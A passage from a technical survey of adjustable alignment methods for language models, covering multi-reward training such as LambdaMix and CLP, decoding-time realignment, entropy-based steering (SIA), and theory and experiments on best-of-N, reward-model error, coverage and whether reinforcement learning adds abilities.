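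Some pairs of rewards hardly need an adjustable balance. In HelpSteer, helpfulness and correctness favoured different responses in only 2.7% of response pairs, and MODPO improved both at every weight. Helpfulness and conciseness disagreed in 77% of response pairs, and no weight improved both. The disagreement rate predicted the results poorly on UltraFeedback, a dataset scored by GPT-4, where it was below 20% for all three pairs of objectives but every trained model got worse on the second objective. Much of the apparent conflict came from long, repetitive answers, and both scores rose when Tsoi and Dönmez restricted repetition.

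*Conditional Language Policy* (Wang, Kidambi and colleagues, 2024) introduced CLP, a method that trains a single model on many sets of reward weights. The model receives the weights and learns to optimize the matching combination of rewards. The weights can appear in the prompt or control a mixture of learned parameters. On two summarization datasets, CLP achieved better trade-offs between rewards than earlier methods for training on several rewards.

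### How LambdaMix trains its adapters

LambdaMix, the method of Karouzos and Aletras, mixes adapters as rewarded soups can, but trains them together. Each reward has its own adapter, and the reward weights, which add up to 1, set the mixture:

W(w) = W₀ + s · (w₁ · B₁A₁ + w₂ · B₂A₂)

Training uses a form of GRPO. At each update, LambdaMix chooses reward weights, mixes the adapters accordingly and generates eight responses to each prompt. It scores every response on both rewards and standardizes each reward within the group. It then adds the standardized scores using the same weights and updates both adapters.

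In one of the published examples, which uses a question about manipulation techniques in marketing, a refusal scored 4.7 for helpfulness and 10.6 for harmlessness, while an explanation scored 8.0 and 7.8. If these two responses formed the whole group, standardizing the scores for each reward would give the better response 0.71 and the worse one −0.71. With a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on harmlessness, the explanation gets 0.8 · 0.71 − 0.2 · 0.71 = 0.42 and the refusal gets −0.42. Training therefore makes the explanation more likely under a mixture that is 80% helpfulness adapter. With a weight of 0.2 on helpfulness, the signs reverse, and training makes the refusal more likely under a mixture dominated by the harmlessness adapter.

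When each reward is standardized, as with the rescaling in Swiss-Knife, equal weights don't mean that one point of helpfulness counts as much as one point of harmlessness. How much each point counts depends on how much that score varies within the group.

Training begins with equal weights on the rewards. From about the 50th of the 500 updates, half of the updates put over 99% of the weight on a single reward, a quarter use equal weights, and the rest use one other balance that gradually shifts towards one side. Many of the balances a user might choose therefore get little direct training, and the model's quality at those balances depends on how well the adapters blend.

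### Results on Qwen3.5-9B and Olmo 3 7B

Karouzos and Aletras tested each adjustable method on 1,354 prompts at eleven balances between helpfulness and harmlessness, using learned reward models to score both. They summarized the results by hypervolume, as Lin and colleagues did for PARM. Each balance is a point on a graph, with one score on each axis, and defines a rectangle that stretches from a fixed low corner to that point. The hypervolume is the total area these rectangles cover, counting overlaps once.

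The calculation rescales both rewards so that −9 becomes 0 and 9 becomes 1. With equal weights, LambdaMix scored 5.59 for helpfulness and 8.49 for harmlessness on Qwen3.5-9B. These scores become 0.81 and 0.97, so this point alone covers an area of 0.79. Because a single point with good scores on both rewards can account for most of a method's hypervolume, the table also gives the range of average scores that a user can reach by changing the weights.

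One competitor, hierarchical mixture of experts (HoE), trains an adapter for each of the two rewards, merges them into a third and trains a router to choose among the three. Another competitor, the specialists, is a set of five models, each trained for one fixed balance of the rewards with GDPO, a variant of GRPO that standardizes each reward separately.

| Method | Training runs | Hypervolume, Qwen3.5-9B | Helpfulness range, Qwen3.5-9B | Harmlessness range, Qwen3.5-9B | Hypervolume, Olmo 3 7B |
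|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LambdaMix | 1 | 0.8735 | 1.93 | 1.98 | 0.7625 |
| Weights in the prompt, as in CLP | 1 | 0.7760 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.4402 |
| HoE | 3 | 0.7602 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.7844 |
| Averaged adapters, as in rewarded soups | 2 | 0.7426 | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.6239 |
| Specialists | 5 | 0.7409 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.4628 |
| Untuned model | 0 | 0.6850 | – | – | 0.3669 |

On Qwen3.5-9B, LambdaMix had the highest hypervolume and by far the widest ranges. Putting the reward weights in the prompt gave the next-highest hypervolume, but changing them had little effect on the responses. LambdaMix was also more predictable, as raising the helpfulness weight in steps of 0.1 lowered average helpfulness once, compared with three times for the prompt method. Scores for individual responses can still move the wrong way. For the marketing question, raising the helpfulness weight from 0 to 0.5 lowered harmlessness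 from 10.6 to 5.8, but raising it further to 1 increased harmlessness to 7.8.

At equal weights, LambdaMix beat all the specialists on both scores, including a second set trained with ordinary GRPO. This is surprising, because a model trained for one balance should have an advantage at that balance. The GDPO specialist trained for equal weights scored 5.04 and 7.75. Each set of specialists was also trained on more data, 160,000 responses compared with 32,000 for LambdaMix.

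In an ablation on Qwen3.5-9B, Karouzos and Aletras trained the same pair of adapters with equal weights throughout, and the hypervolume still reached 0.8203. This suggests that nearly half of LambdaMix's lead over the prompt method doesn't depend on varying the weights during training. That part of the lead may come from having two adapters, since each specialist has only one. The wide ranges do depend on varying both the adapter mixture and the reward weights during training. They shrank to 0.12 and 0.17 with fixed weights, and stayed below 0.2 when training varied only one of the two.

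The ranking was different on Olmo 3 7B, where HoE had a higher hypervolume than LambdaMix and wider ranges (6.1 and 6.6, compared with 3.7 and 4.9). HoE also did better than LambdaMix on Olmo in a second task, which rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems and compliance with formatting instructions. HoE used three times as many training responses, which may explain some of its lead.

The mathematics task used automatic checks instead of learned reward models, and LambdaMix performed best on it with all three Qwen models. On the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6, moving all the weight from formatting to correctness raised accuracy from 47% to 95% and lowered formatting compliance from 98% to 75%.

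In a third task, models had to remove personal clues from online comments while keeping the wording. On Qwen3.5-9B, the standard version of LambdaMix reached a hypervolume of 0.386, below averaged adapters at 0.419 and HoE at 0.429. A version of LambdaMix that did not standardize each reward separately reached 0.438. A developer would have to test both versions on each new pair of rewards.

Karouzos and Aletras discuss GenARM and PARM but did not test them in their experiments, so it is unclear whether LambdaMix offers better compromises than a frozen model steered by PARM. PARM also follows new reward weights immediately, but it must run a guide model for every token.

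### Changing the steering strength after training

LambdaMix adjusts the balance between rewards. Decoding-time realignment (DeRa), the logit-mixing method of Liu and colleagues, adjusts β instead. Dividing the trained model's probabilities by the reference model's leaves a factor proportional to exp(r/β). Raising that factor to the power λ gives exp(λr/β), the factor for a model trained with β/λ:

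π_β/λ(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · [π_β(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]^λ

In the three-response example with β = 1, setting λ to 2 in this formula gives exactly the tilted probabilities for β = 0.5, which are 0.13, 0.35 and 0.52. DeRa normalizes at each token, as proxy tuning does, so it gives 0.16, 0.34 and 0.50.

Liu and colleagues compared DeRa with retrained models on Reddit summaries, with β ranging from 0.2 down to 0.01. PaLM 2 judged responses to 1,000 prompts, and the results of the two approaches generally agreed, even at λ above 1. Both sets of results showed that the original β of 0.1 was too high. A developer can therefore use DeRa to find a good β, retrain once at that value and serve a single model at the ordinary cost.

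Very high values of λ degraded the output. When a version of PaLM 2 rewrote a list of arguments as prose, λ = 2 reduced invented content, but λ = 5 produced copied sentences and stray symbols. Averaging the two models' parameters instead of their logits avoids doubling the compute needed for serving, but Liu and colleagues found that it performed worse.

Mixing the logits of two models trained for different settings can also fail. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with an adjustable level of caution. At a level of 0.2, for example, training maximizes the average reward of the worst fifth of responses. A small network converts the level into a mixture of five parameter sets, an approach related to CLP.

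On a safety test with Pythia-70M, a very small model, this adjustable model scored 8.54 at level 0.2, which was not used in its training. A model trained specifically for that level scored 8.58, and mixing the logits of two models trained for nearby levels scored 7.20. Prompting was also less effective than changing the parameters, which is consistent with the LambdaMix experiments, where the prompt method had narrow ranges.

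### Realignment with one extra layer

*Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) presents two ways to avoid keeping both of DeRa's models in memory. One of them, training-time realignment (TrRa), trains a single model to reproduce the mixed probabilities for a chosen λ. This model costs no more to serve than an ordinary one, but its λ is fixed.

Zhu and colleagues applied TrRa to a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model and a version of it trained further to improve its mathematics. With λ = 1.5, the new model solved 41% of AIME 2024 problems, compared with 30% for the original and 38% for the mathematics-trained version. Its responses on three mathematics benchmarks used 37% fewer tokens than the original's, which made it cheaper to serve. Training the new model took only 200 steps, but training the mathematics-trained version had already taken 3,800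 GPU-hours.

Inference-time realignment (InRa) keeps λ adjustable. It copies the model's bottom layer, sets the copy to pass its input through unchanged at first, and trains only the copy. During generation, InRa runs the text through the model both with and without the added layer and mixes the two sets of logits as DeRa does.

For Qwen2.5-7B, InRa's extra layer has 222 million parameters, or about 0.4 GB, whereas DeRa needs a second full model of over 14 GB. But the two paths stay separate through all the remaining layers, so InRa still does about twice the arithmetic of an ordinary model and needs twice the cache. Zhu and colleagues report that throughput can fall even in vLLM, but give no figure.

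The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B before and after DPO training, with another language model as the judge. Arena-Hard is a test of difficult user requests. The second-turn score measures how well a model handles a follow-up question, on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Method | Arena-Hard win rate | Second-turn score |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 8.3% | 7.01 |
| Full DPO | 45.5% | 7.80 |
| DeRa, λ = 2 | 58.0% | 8.28 |
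| InRa, λ = 0.5 | 30.5% | 7.53 |
| InRa, λ = 1 | 45.1% | 6.70 |
| InRa, λ = 2 | 50.3% | 5.58 |

InRa with λ = 1 matched full DPO on Arena-Hard, but stronger steering made follow-up answers worse. Zhu and colleagues attribute this decline to InRa's preference data, which contained only single-turn conversations. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics also fell, from 82% without steering to 66% at λ = 2.

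The model's behavior can change abruptly with λ. Zhu and colleagues trained another InRa layer to give short answers and added it to a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model. On AIME 2024, raising λ from 0.5 to 0.75 cut the average response from 8,718 tokens to 712, and accuracy from 43% to 11%. A developer who wanted moderately short reasoning would have few settings to choose from between those two values.

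### What a new reward still requires

All these methods adjust a reward, or the balance between rewards, available during training. No setting of LambdaMix's weights can penalize invented facts if neither reward measured them, and DeRa can only strengthen or weaken what the trained model has learned.

Adding a reward to rewarded soups is fairly easy because the developer only has to train one more model from the shared starting point and include it in the average. LambdaMix trains its adapters jointly, so a new reward would probably require repeating that training, as it does for PARM. Karouzos and Aletras have tested LambdaMix with only two rewards at a time. Moving LambdaMix to a new base model would also require new adapters, because the existing ones are corrections to the old model's weight matrices.

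The training run can be short. LambdaMix generated 32,000 responses to train on a pair of rewards. Best-of-8 generates seven extra responses per request, so it would generate that many extra in about 4,600 requests. This count excludes the weight updates and any work to build the new reward model, but a busy service could offset the compute used by such a run within a day.

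## Steered Qwen3 and Llama 3 base models, and the limits of a frozen model

A controller spares the developer from training the large model, but it can only choose among responses that the frozen model might produce. Base models are a demanding test of this limit because they have learned to continue text but not to follow instructions. In *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) steered base models from Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's Llama 3 families and compared them with the official instruction-following versions. The steered Qwen3 models matched the official ones on most benchmarks. The steered Llama 3 models matched them on safety, but not on helpfulness or honesty.

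### Steering only the uncertain tokens

The method, Sparse Inference-time Alignment (SIA), uses a value model that scores unfinished text, much like the prefix scorer in Controlled Decoding. CD-FUDGE trains its scorer to predict the final reward at every position. SIA's loss requires only that the predictions for a response average out to its reward:

L = { (1/T) · Σ_t V(x, y₁…y_t) − r(x,y) }²

For a two-token response with a reward of 1, predictions of 1 and 1 satisfy this loss, and so do predictions of 0 and 2. SIA's scores therefore need not equal the expected final reward, and the theory behind Controlled Decoding doesn't strictly cover them. They still worked better than scores trained with the CD-FUDGE target. When Hu and colleagues steered every token of Qwen3-1.7B, the average score on AlpacaEval, a set of everyday instructions, rose from 1.81 to 3.13 with the CD-FUDGE target and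 to 5.53 with the averaged one.

They also inserted the phrase "Banana elephant purple" into responses. When the phrase appeared anywhere but at the start, the new value model for Qwen3 lowered its score by 4.5 to 4.8 standard deviations, compared with 1.2 to 1.7 for the older kind of value model. The new model's scores seem to work more as a running judgement of quality than as a forecast.

SIA consults the value model only where the frozen model is uncertain, as measured by the entropy of its next-token probabilities:

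H = −Σ_z π_ref(z | x, y₁…y_t) · log π_ref(z | x, y₁…y_t)

Entropy is zero when one token is certain. With natural logarithms, it is 0.69 for two equally likely tokens and 1.10 for three. If the entropy H exceeds a threshold, SIA scores the ten most likely tokens and multiplies their probabilities by exp(V/β). Otherwise it leaves the frozen model's probabilities unchanged. A threshold of about 1.0 worked best for most models and tasks, so SIA typically intervenes when three tokens are equally likely but not when only two are.

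Hu and colleagues also tried other rules for choosing which tokens to steer, such as picking random tokens, the first few tokens or tokens with unusual attention patterns. Choosing tokens by entropy worked best overall. Steering the first few tokens was competitive on safety, because uncertainty about harmful requests is concentrated near the start of a response.

Most models scored highest with 20% to 80% of tokens steered, and steering more than that either didn't help or made the responses worse. This is likely because each intervention also introduces the value model's errors, and the frozen model often needs no correction when it is confident.

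### The savings against best-of-8

Steering about 20% of tokens was enough to match best-of-8 in most settings. In the main experiments, the value model was as large as the frozen model, so one pass of either model over one token can count as one unit of compute. Scoring ten candidates at a fifth of the positions takes 2 units per output token. Hu and colleagues compare this with 8 units for generating eight responses.

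A fuller count adds 1 unit for SIA's own generation and 0.8 for the value model to process the tokens it doesn't steer, bringing SIA's total to 3.8 units. Best-of-8 needs another 8 units to score its responses, bringing its total to 16. The saving is about fourfold by either count.

SIA can also improve the candidates for best-of-N. On an H200 GPU, Hu and colleagues found that combining the two methods matched the quality of ordinary best-of-N while cutting sampling time from 58.5 seconds to 10.7 on Qwen3-1.7B and from 51.5 to 2.7 on Llama-3.2-3B. The combination roughly doubled memory use. These tests processed one prompt at a time, so they don't show how many users a busy server could handle.

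Smaller value models can reduce the cost further. A value model with four billion parameters successfully steered Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion.

### How close the steered models came

Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B supplied the rewards for training the value models, and Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B was the judge for the main results. Both belong to the same family of reward models and probably share many preferences. This favours the steered models, because the official versions weren't optimized for a Skywork reward.

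Skywork scores have no fixed scale, so Hu and colleagues had GPT-4o score 100 responses per test from 1 to 10.

| Model and test | Skywork, base | Skywork, steered | Skywork, official | GPT-4o, base | GPT-4o, steered | GPT-4o, official |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, harmful requests | −10.27 | 12.66 | 7.52 | 3.27 | 8.17 | 5.61 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, general instructions | 2.55 | 6.20 | 4.20 | 6.66 | 6.97 | 6.95 |
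| Qwen3-4B, harmful requests | 3.67 | 15.45 | 17.92 | 6.63 | 9.34 | 8.84 |
| Qwen3-4B, general instructions | 2.39 | 11.07 | 10.06 | 7.17 | 7.69 | 7.62 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, harmful requests | −23.34 | 0.95 | 4.14 | 1.53 | 5.33 | 9.04 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, general instructions | −12.50 | 1.37 | 11.06 | 3.99 | 6.25 | 7.37 |

The Qwen3 results hold up with GPT-4o as the judge, but Llama's success on safety doesn't. Steering closed 88% of the gap between the base and official Llama models on harmful requests by the Skywork scores, but only 51% by GPT-4o's, which is less than the 67% on general instructions. GPT-4o graded helpfulness, accuracy and detail as well as harmlessness, so it may have penalized safe responses that were badly written.

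Hu and colleagues attribute the difference between the families to the fluency of the base models. Across two benchmarks, the Llama models repeated 17% to 21% of their three-word sequences, compared with 3% to 7% for Qwen3. The Llama models also copied more words from the prompt. When asked how to wrap a present, the Llama-3.2-3B base model compared the task to a calculus problem, while Qwen3-4B gave numbered steps.

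Another example suggests that Qwen3 had a head start in safety too. When asked for help hacking a company's database, the unsteered Qwen3-4B base model refused and called itself an AI language model programmed by OpenAI. Its pretraining text probably included conversations with chatbots. If so, SIA only had to make an existing behaviour more common, whereas the Llama models seldom wrote a coherent answer for SIA to favour.

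### When the desired response is rare

How rare a response can be before steering fails depends on the kind of controller. Suppose a behaviour has probability p under the reference model and earns Δ more reward than any other response, all of which score the same. The tilted distribution multiplies its odds by exp(Δ/β), so raising its probability to one half requires

p/(1 − p) · exp(Δ/β) = 1

For p = 1/10,000, the reward advantage must be log 9,999 = 9.2 times β. The drift is

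½ · log(0.5/0.0001) + ½ · log(0.5/0.9999) = 4.26 − 0.35 = 3.9 nats

The table repeats the calculation for other probabilities and adds the number of samples needed to find the behaviour.

| Reference probability | Chance of appearing in 16 samples | Samples for an even chance | Reward advantage for a probability of one half | Drift in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 81% | 7 | 2.2β | 0.5 |
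| 1 in 100 | 15% | 69 | 4.6β | 1.6 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.16% | 6,932 | 9.2β | 3.9 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0016% | 693,147 | 13.8β | 6.2 |
| 0 | 0 | No number is enough | No finite reward is enough | Infinite |

The required reward and drift grow slowly as the behaviour gets rarer. Mudgal and colleagues compared policies with drifts of up to 10 nats, so 3.9 nats is well within the usual range. The problem for best-of-N is the number of samples needed to find the behaviour at all, which grows in proportion to 1/p.

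Token-by-token controllers can sometimes avoid this problem. If a response is rare because it requires four unlikely tokens, each with a probability of one in ten, an accurate scorer can raise their probabilities one at a time. But if it is rare because of a single token with a probability of one in 10,000, SIA will almost certainly leave that token out of its ten candidates, which reduces its probability to zero. SIA also doesn't intervene when the frozen model gives a wrong token a very high probability, because the entropy is then low. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that some low-entropy tokens can have large effects on the rest of the response.

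### Coverage and the cost of an imperfect reward

Even with unlimited samples, a controller has to recognize a good response when it finds one. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, connect this problem to coverage. For a target policy π*, which one would like to match, they define the coverage coefficient

C = E[π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)], with y drawn from π*

C is 1 if the target policy equals the reference model, and a higher C means worse coverage. If the target policy always shows a behaviour that the reference model shows one time in 100, and the two are otherwise identical, C is 100.

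Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error on responses from the reference model. Huang and colleagues prove that for any alignment method and any permitted C of at least 16, there is a case in which the method's average true reward falls short of the target's by at least

¼ · √(C · ε²)

With C = 100 and ε = 0.1, the shortfall is 0.25, or a quarter of the scale if rewards run from 0 to 1.

A reward model can have a low average error and still make a serious mistake. Suppose that one response in 100 is excellent, with a true reward of 1, and another one in 100 looks similar but contains a subtle error, so its true reward is 0. The reward model gives both 0.5 and correctly gives all the others 0. Its mean squared error is only 0.02 · 0.25 = 0.005. But a method that relies only on this reward model has to guess between the two, so it earns 0.5 on average, while the best policy earns 1.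 Drawing more samples would produce more copies of both responses without identifying the better one.

Training a model on the same fixed reward model would leave the same uncertainty. New preference labels or a better checker would help either approach.

### Why best-of-N gets worse at large N

Drawing more candidates makes best-of-N more likely to find a good response, but also more likely to find one that the reward model badly overrates. If one response in 10,000 is worthless but gets the highest score, best-of-10 returns it for about 0.1% of requests and best-of-10,000 returns it for 63%.

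Huang and colleagues prove an upper bound on the shortfall that contains both effects. Without constants and logarithms, and with rewards between 0 and 1, it is

C/N + ε · √N

The table uses C = 10 and ε = 0.01. Because of the missing constants, only the pattern is meaningful.

| N | Good responses not found, C/N | Overrated responses selected, ε · √N | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1.03 |
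| 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

No choice of N makes both terms small. In the worst case, even with the best N, best-of-N's shortfall is proportional to ε^(2/3), so it shrinks more slowly as ε falls than the general lower bound, which is proportional to ε.

Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, limits how much a high score can raise the probability of a rare response. It replaces the KL penalty with one based on the chi-squared divergence, which grows faster when a policy strongly favours rare responses. The ideal policy becomes

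π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · max { 0, [r(x,y) − λ(x)] / β }

where λ(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Above the threshold λ, a response's weight rises in a straight line with its reward, not exponentially. In the three-response example with β = 0.25, this policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0, 0.67 and 0.33. The ordinary tilted distribution with β = 0.25 gives 0.004, 0.08 and 0.91, so it relies much more on the reward model being right about the rare response C. The same β doesn't mean the same strength under the two penalties, but a straight line always limits extreme scores more than an exponential does.

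To sample from this policy, the algorithm draws N responses and uses their rewards to estimate λ. It then goes through a set of candidates, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first it accepts. This takes roughly as many samples as the maximum reward divided by β, or about 10 for a maximum reward of 1 and β = 0.1. With the exponential tilt, the same procedure could take about exp(10), or 22,000.

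With a suitable β, the shortfall matches the lower bound up to a constant factor. For any fixed β, the guarantee still holds as N grows, so extra samples can't lower the expected reward below the guaranteed level.

The pessimistic method's advantage was smaller in experiments. Huang and colleagues compared it with best-of-8,192 on Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model. On grade-school mathematics with a weak reward model of 1.4 billion parameters, best-of-8,192 lowered accuracy by 5.6%, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%. With a reward model of seven billion parameters, best-of-8,192 raised accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic method by 12.4%. Many of the differences across the three sets of tasks were not statistically significant. The comparison also favored the pessimistic method, because it used the best β for each task while N was fixed at 8,192.

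### The 2026 reassessment

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that the unfavourable result for best-of-N depends on how one measures success. Average true reward is hard to interpret when people have only compared pairs of responses, so Sriraman and Block use the win rate instead. They measure the reward model's error by how often it disagrees with the true ranking of two responses from the reference model.

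These measures suit best-of-N better, because the pairwise error, like best-of-N, depends only on how the reward model ranks responses. The win rate also limits the effect of rare, extreme rewards, since an answer that is a hundred times better still counts as one win. Sriraman and Block prove that, for the win rate, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor and the chi-squared method can do much worse.

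Best-of-N still overoptimizes when N is too large. The proposed remedy is to draw N responses, keep the top 1/M by reward and return one of these at random. With M = 16 and N = 1,600, the method returns one of the best 100. However large N is, no response becomes much more than M times as likely as it is under the reference model. In the earlier example, the overrated response would appear about 0.16% of the time, compared with 63% for best-of-10,000.

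This protection also limits how often the method returns excellent responses. If a correct proof has a probability of one in 10,000, the method with M = 16 returns it only 0.16% of the time, even if the reward model ranks it first and the server draws a million candidates. That is the same chance as finding it in 16 samples. A developer with an exact proof checker is better off taking the highest-scoring response. The limit is useful when the reward model is unreliable, but the developer still has to tune M. Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-N to remain the main choice where its decline at large N doesn't matter.

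### Whether training escapes the limit

In theory, KL-regularized training can't add responses that the reference model never gives, because its ideal policy is the same tilted distribution.

In practice, training has two advantages. First, its gains accumulate. If each round doubled the odds of a behaviour, about 13 rounds would raise them from one in 10,000 to even, while a controller starts from one in 10,000 at every request. Second, all prompts share the same weights, so learning from one prompt can improve responses to others. The formula for the tilted distribution omits this effect because it treats each prompt separately. But GRPO still depends on coverage, and with groups of eight responses, a behaviour this rare would at first appear in only about one group in 1,250.

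Researchers test whether training adds abilities with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k responses is correct. Unlike best-of-N, it assumes that someone can always recognize the correct response. To reduce noise, they usually generate n responses, count the c correct ones and calculate the chance that a random selection of k would include one:

pass@k = 1 − (ways to choose k wrong responses) / (ways to choose any k responses)

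If one of four responses is correct, three of the six possible pairs contain only wrong answers, so pass@2 is 50%.

Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@k at the same time. Suppose a base model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 2%. Its pass@1 is 6%, but its pass@256 is over 99%. If training raises the first rate to 60% and lowers the second to zero, pass@1 rises to 30% and pass@256 falls to 50%.

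Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. In one experiment, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell steadily. On the Minerva mathematics problems, a 32B base model scored about nine points higher than its trained version at k = 128. In the perplexity tests, the base model was already likely to write the trained model's solutions.

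A correct answer to a mathematics problem can be a lucky guess, so Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on 25 grade-school problems that it solved less than 5% of the time. It had produced at least one valid solution to 24 of them. Changing the training algorithm made little difference. Models trained with six methods, including PPO and GRPO, all had a pass@1 more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256.

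The frozen model could therefore be the better choice on these benchmarks for a developer who has an exact checker and can draw hundreds of samples. The trained model is clearly better when each request gets only one response. A developer with only a learned reward model can't count on reaching the base model's pass@256, because best-of-N may select a wrong answer that the reward model overrates.

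### Evidence from factual recall and search agents

Later experiments show that training can improve answers to questions it never covered. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train models to answer factual questions directly, without written reasoning. Even after they removed test questions about facts that appeared in the training data, accuracy rose by about 27% on average in relative terms. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 30.2% to 46.4%, while DPO on stored pairs reached only 30.5%.

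On Natural Questions, the trained models correctly answered 6% to 13% of the test questions whose answers had not appeared in 128 samples from the original model. But an answer with a probability of 1% has a 28% chance of not appearing in 128 samples, so its absence doesn't show that the model lacked the fact. Yang and colleagues conclude that training made existing knowledge easier to recall.

Their pass@k results support this. One or two samples from a trained model did as well as 16 or 32 from the original, but the gap had narrowed considerably by k = 256. Training did not meaningfully improve accuracy on SimpleQA, where the original models answered only about 4% to 5% of questions correctly.

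The same study suggests that rare successes are valuable for training. Questions with no correct answer in 128 initial samples made up about 18% of the training data, yet training on them alone produced 83% of the full gain. Correct answers to these questions occasionally appeared during training, and GRPO then made them more common.

The most direct support for the claim that reinforcement learning adds new abilities comes from an experiment with search agents. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) extended pass@k with a limit T on how many rounds an agent can use its search tool. They tested Qwen2.5-7B on 100 questions where the agent needs the result of one search to write the next, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality.

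| Agent | Questions solved at least once in 64 attempts |
|---|---|
| Original model | 77 |
| Fine-tuned on expert demonstrations | 73 |
| Trained with GRPO on the same 200 problems | 81 |

The original model was slightly ahead on a single attempt, at 36.3% against 33.5%, and the GRPO model overtook it at about four attempts. Yue and colleagues found the reverse. But the two models differed on only six questions, of which the GRPO model solved five and the original solved one. If the two were equally able, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 22% of the time. The original model would also fail all 64 attempts more than half the time on a question that it solves in 1% of attempts.

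The contrast with fine-tuning is more convincing, since the GRPO model solved nine questions that the fine-tuned model missed, and the reverse happened only once. Fine-tuning reduced the variety of searches to about a third of the original model's, while GRPO slightly increased it. Zhai and colleagues think the GRPO model improved because it shifted towards strategies that the original model already used, an explanation that fits the results on factual recall.

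Gains from training can also carry over to different tasks. In *KARL* (2026), Databricks AI Research used reinforcement learning to train a search agent on two kinds of task, finding a specific entity and writing biomedical reports. The agent also improved on four other kinds of search task. Sampling still helped after training, and with ten parallel attempts the agent matched Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's strongest model in the comparison.

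Much of the disagreement comes from treating ability as something a model either has or lacks. A language model gives almost every sequence of tokens some positive probability, so even a very weak model would eventually write a correct proof given enough attempts. In practice, the model needs to succeed within a practical number of attempts. By that standard, reinforcement learning extends what a developer can get from a model in one or a few responses, even when it adds no knowledge. The evidence here comes mostly from open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, and longer training on larger models could produce greater gains.

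Developers can also improve the frozen model's coverage before steering it. Yue and colleagues found that distillation from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, raised a 7B model's pass@k at every k they tested. The 7B model learned from solutions it would rarely or never have written itself. Adding a search result to the prompt can have a similar effect without training. For example, a model is far more likely to state a director's nationality correctly when the prompt contains it.
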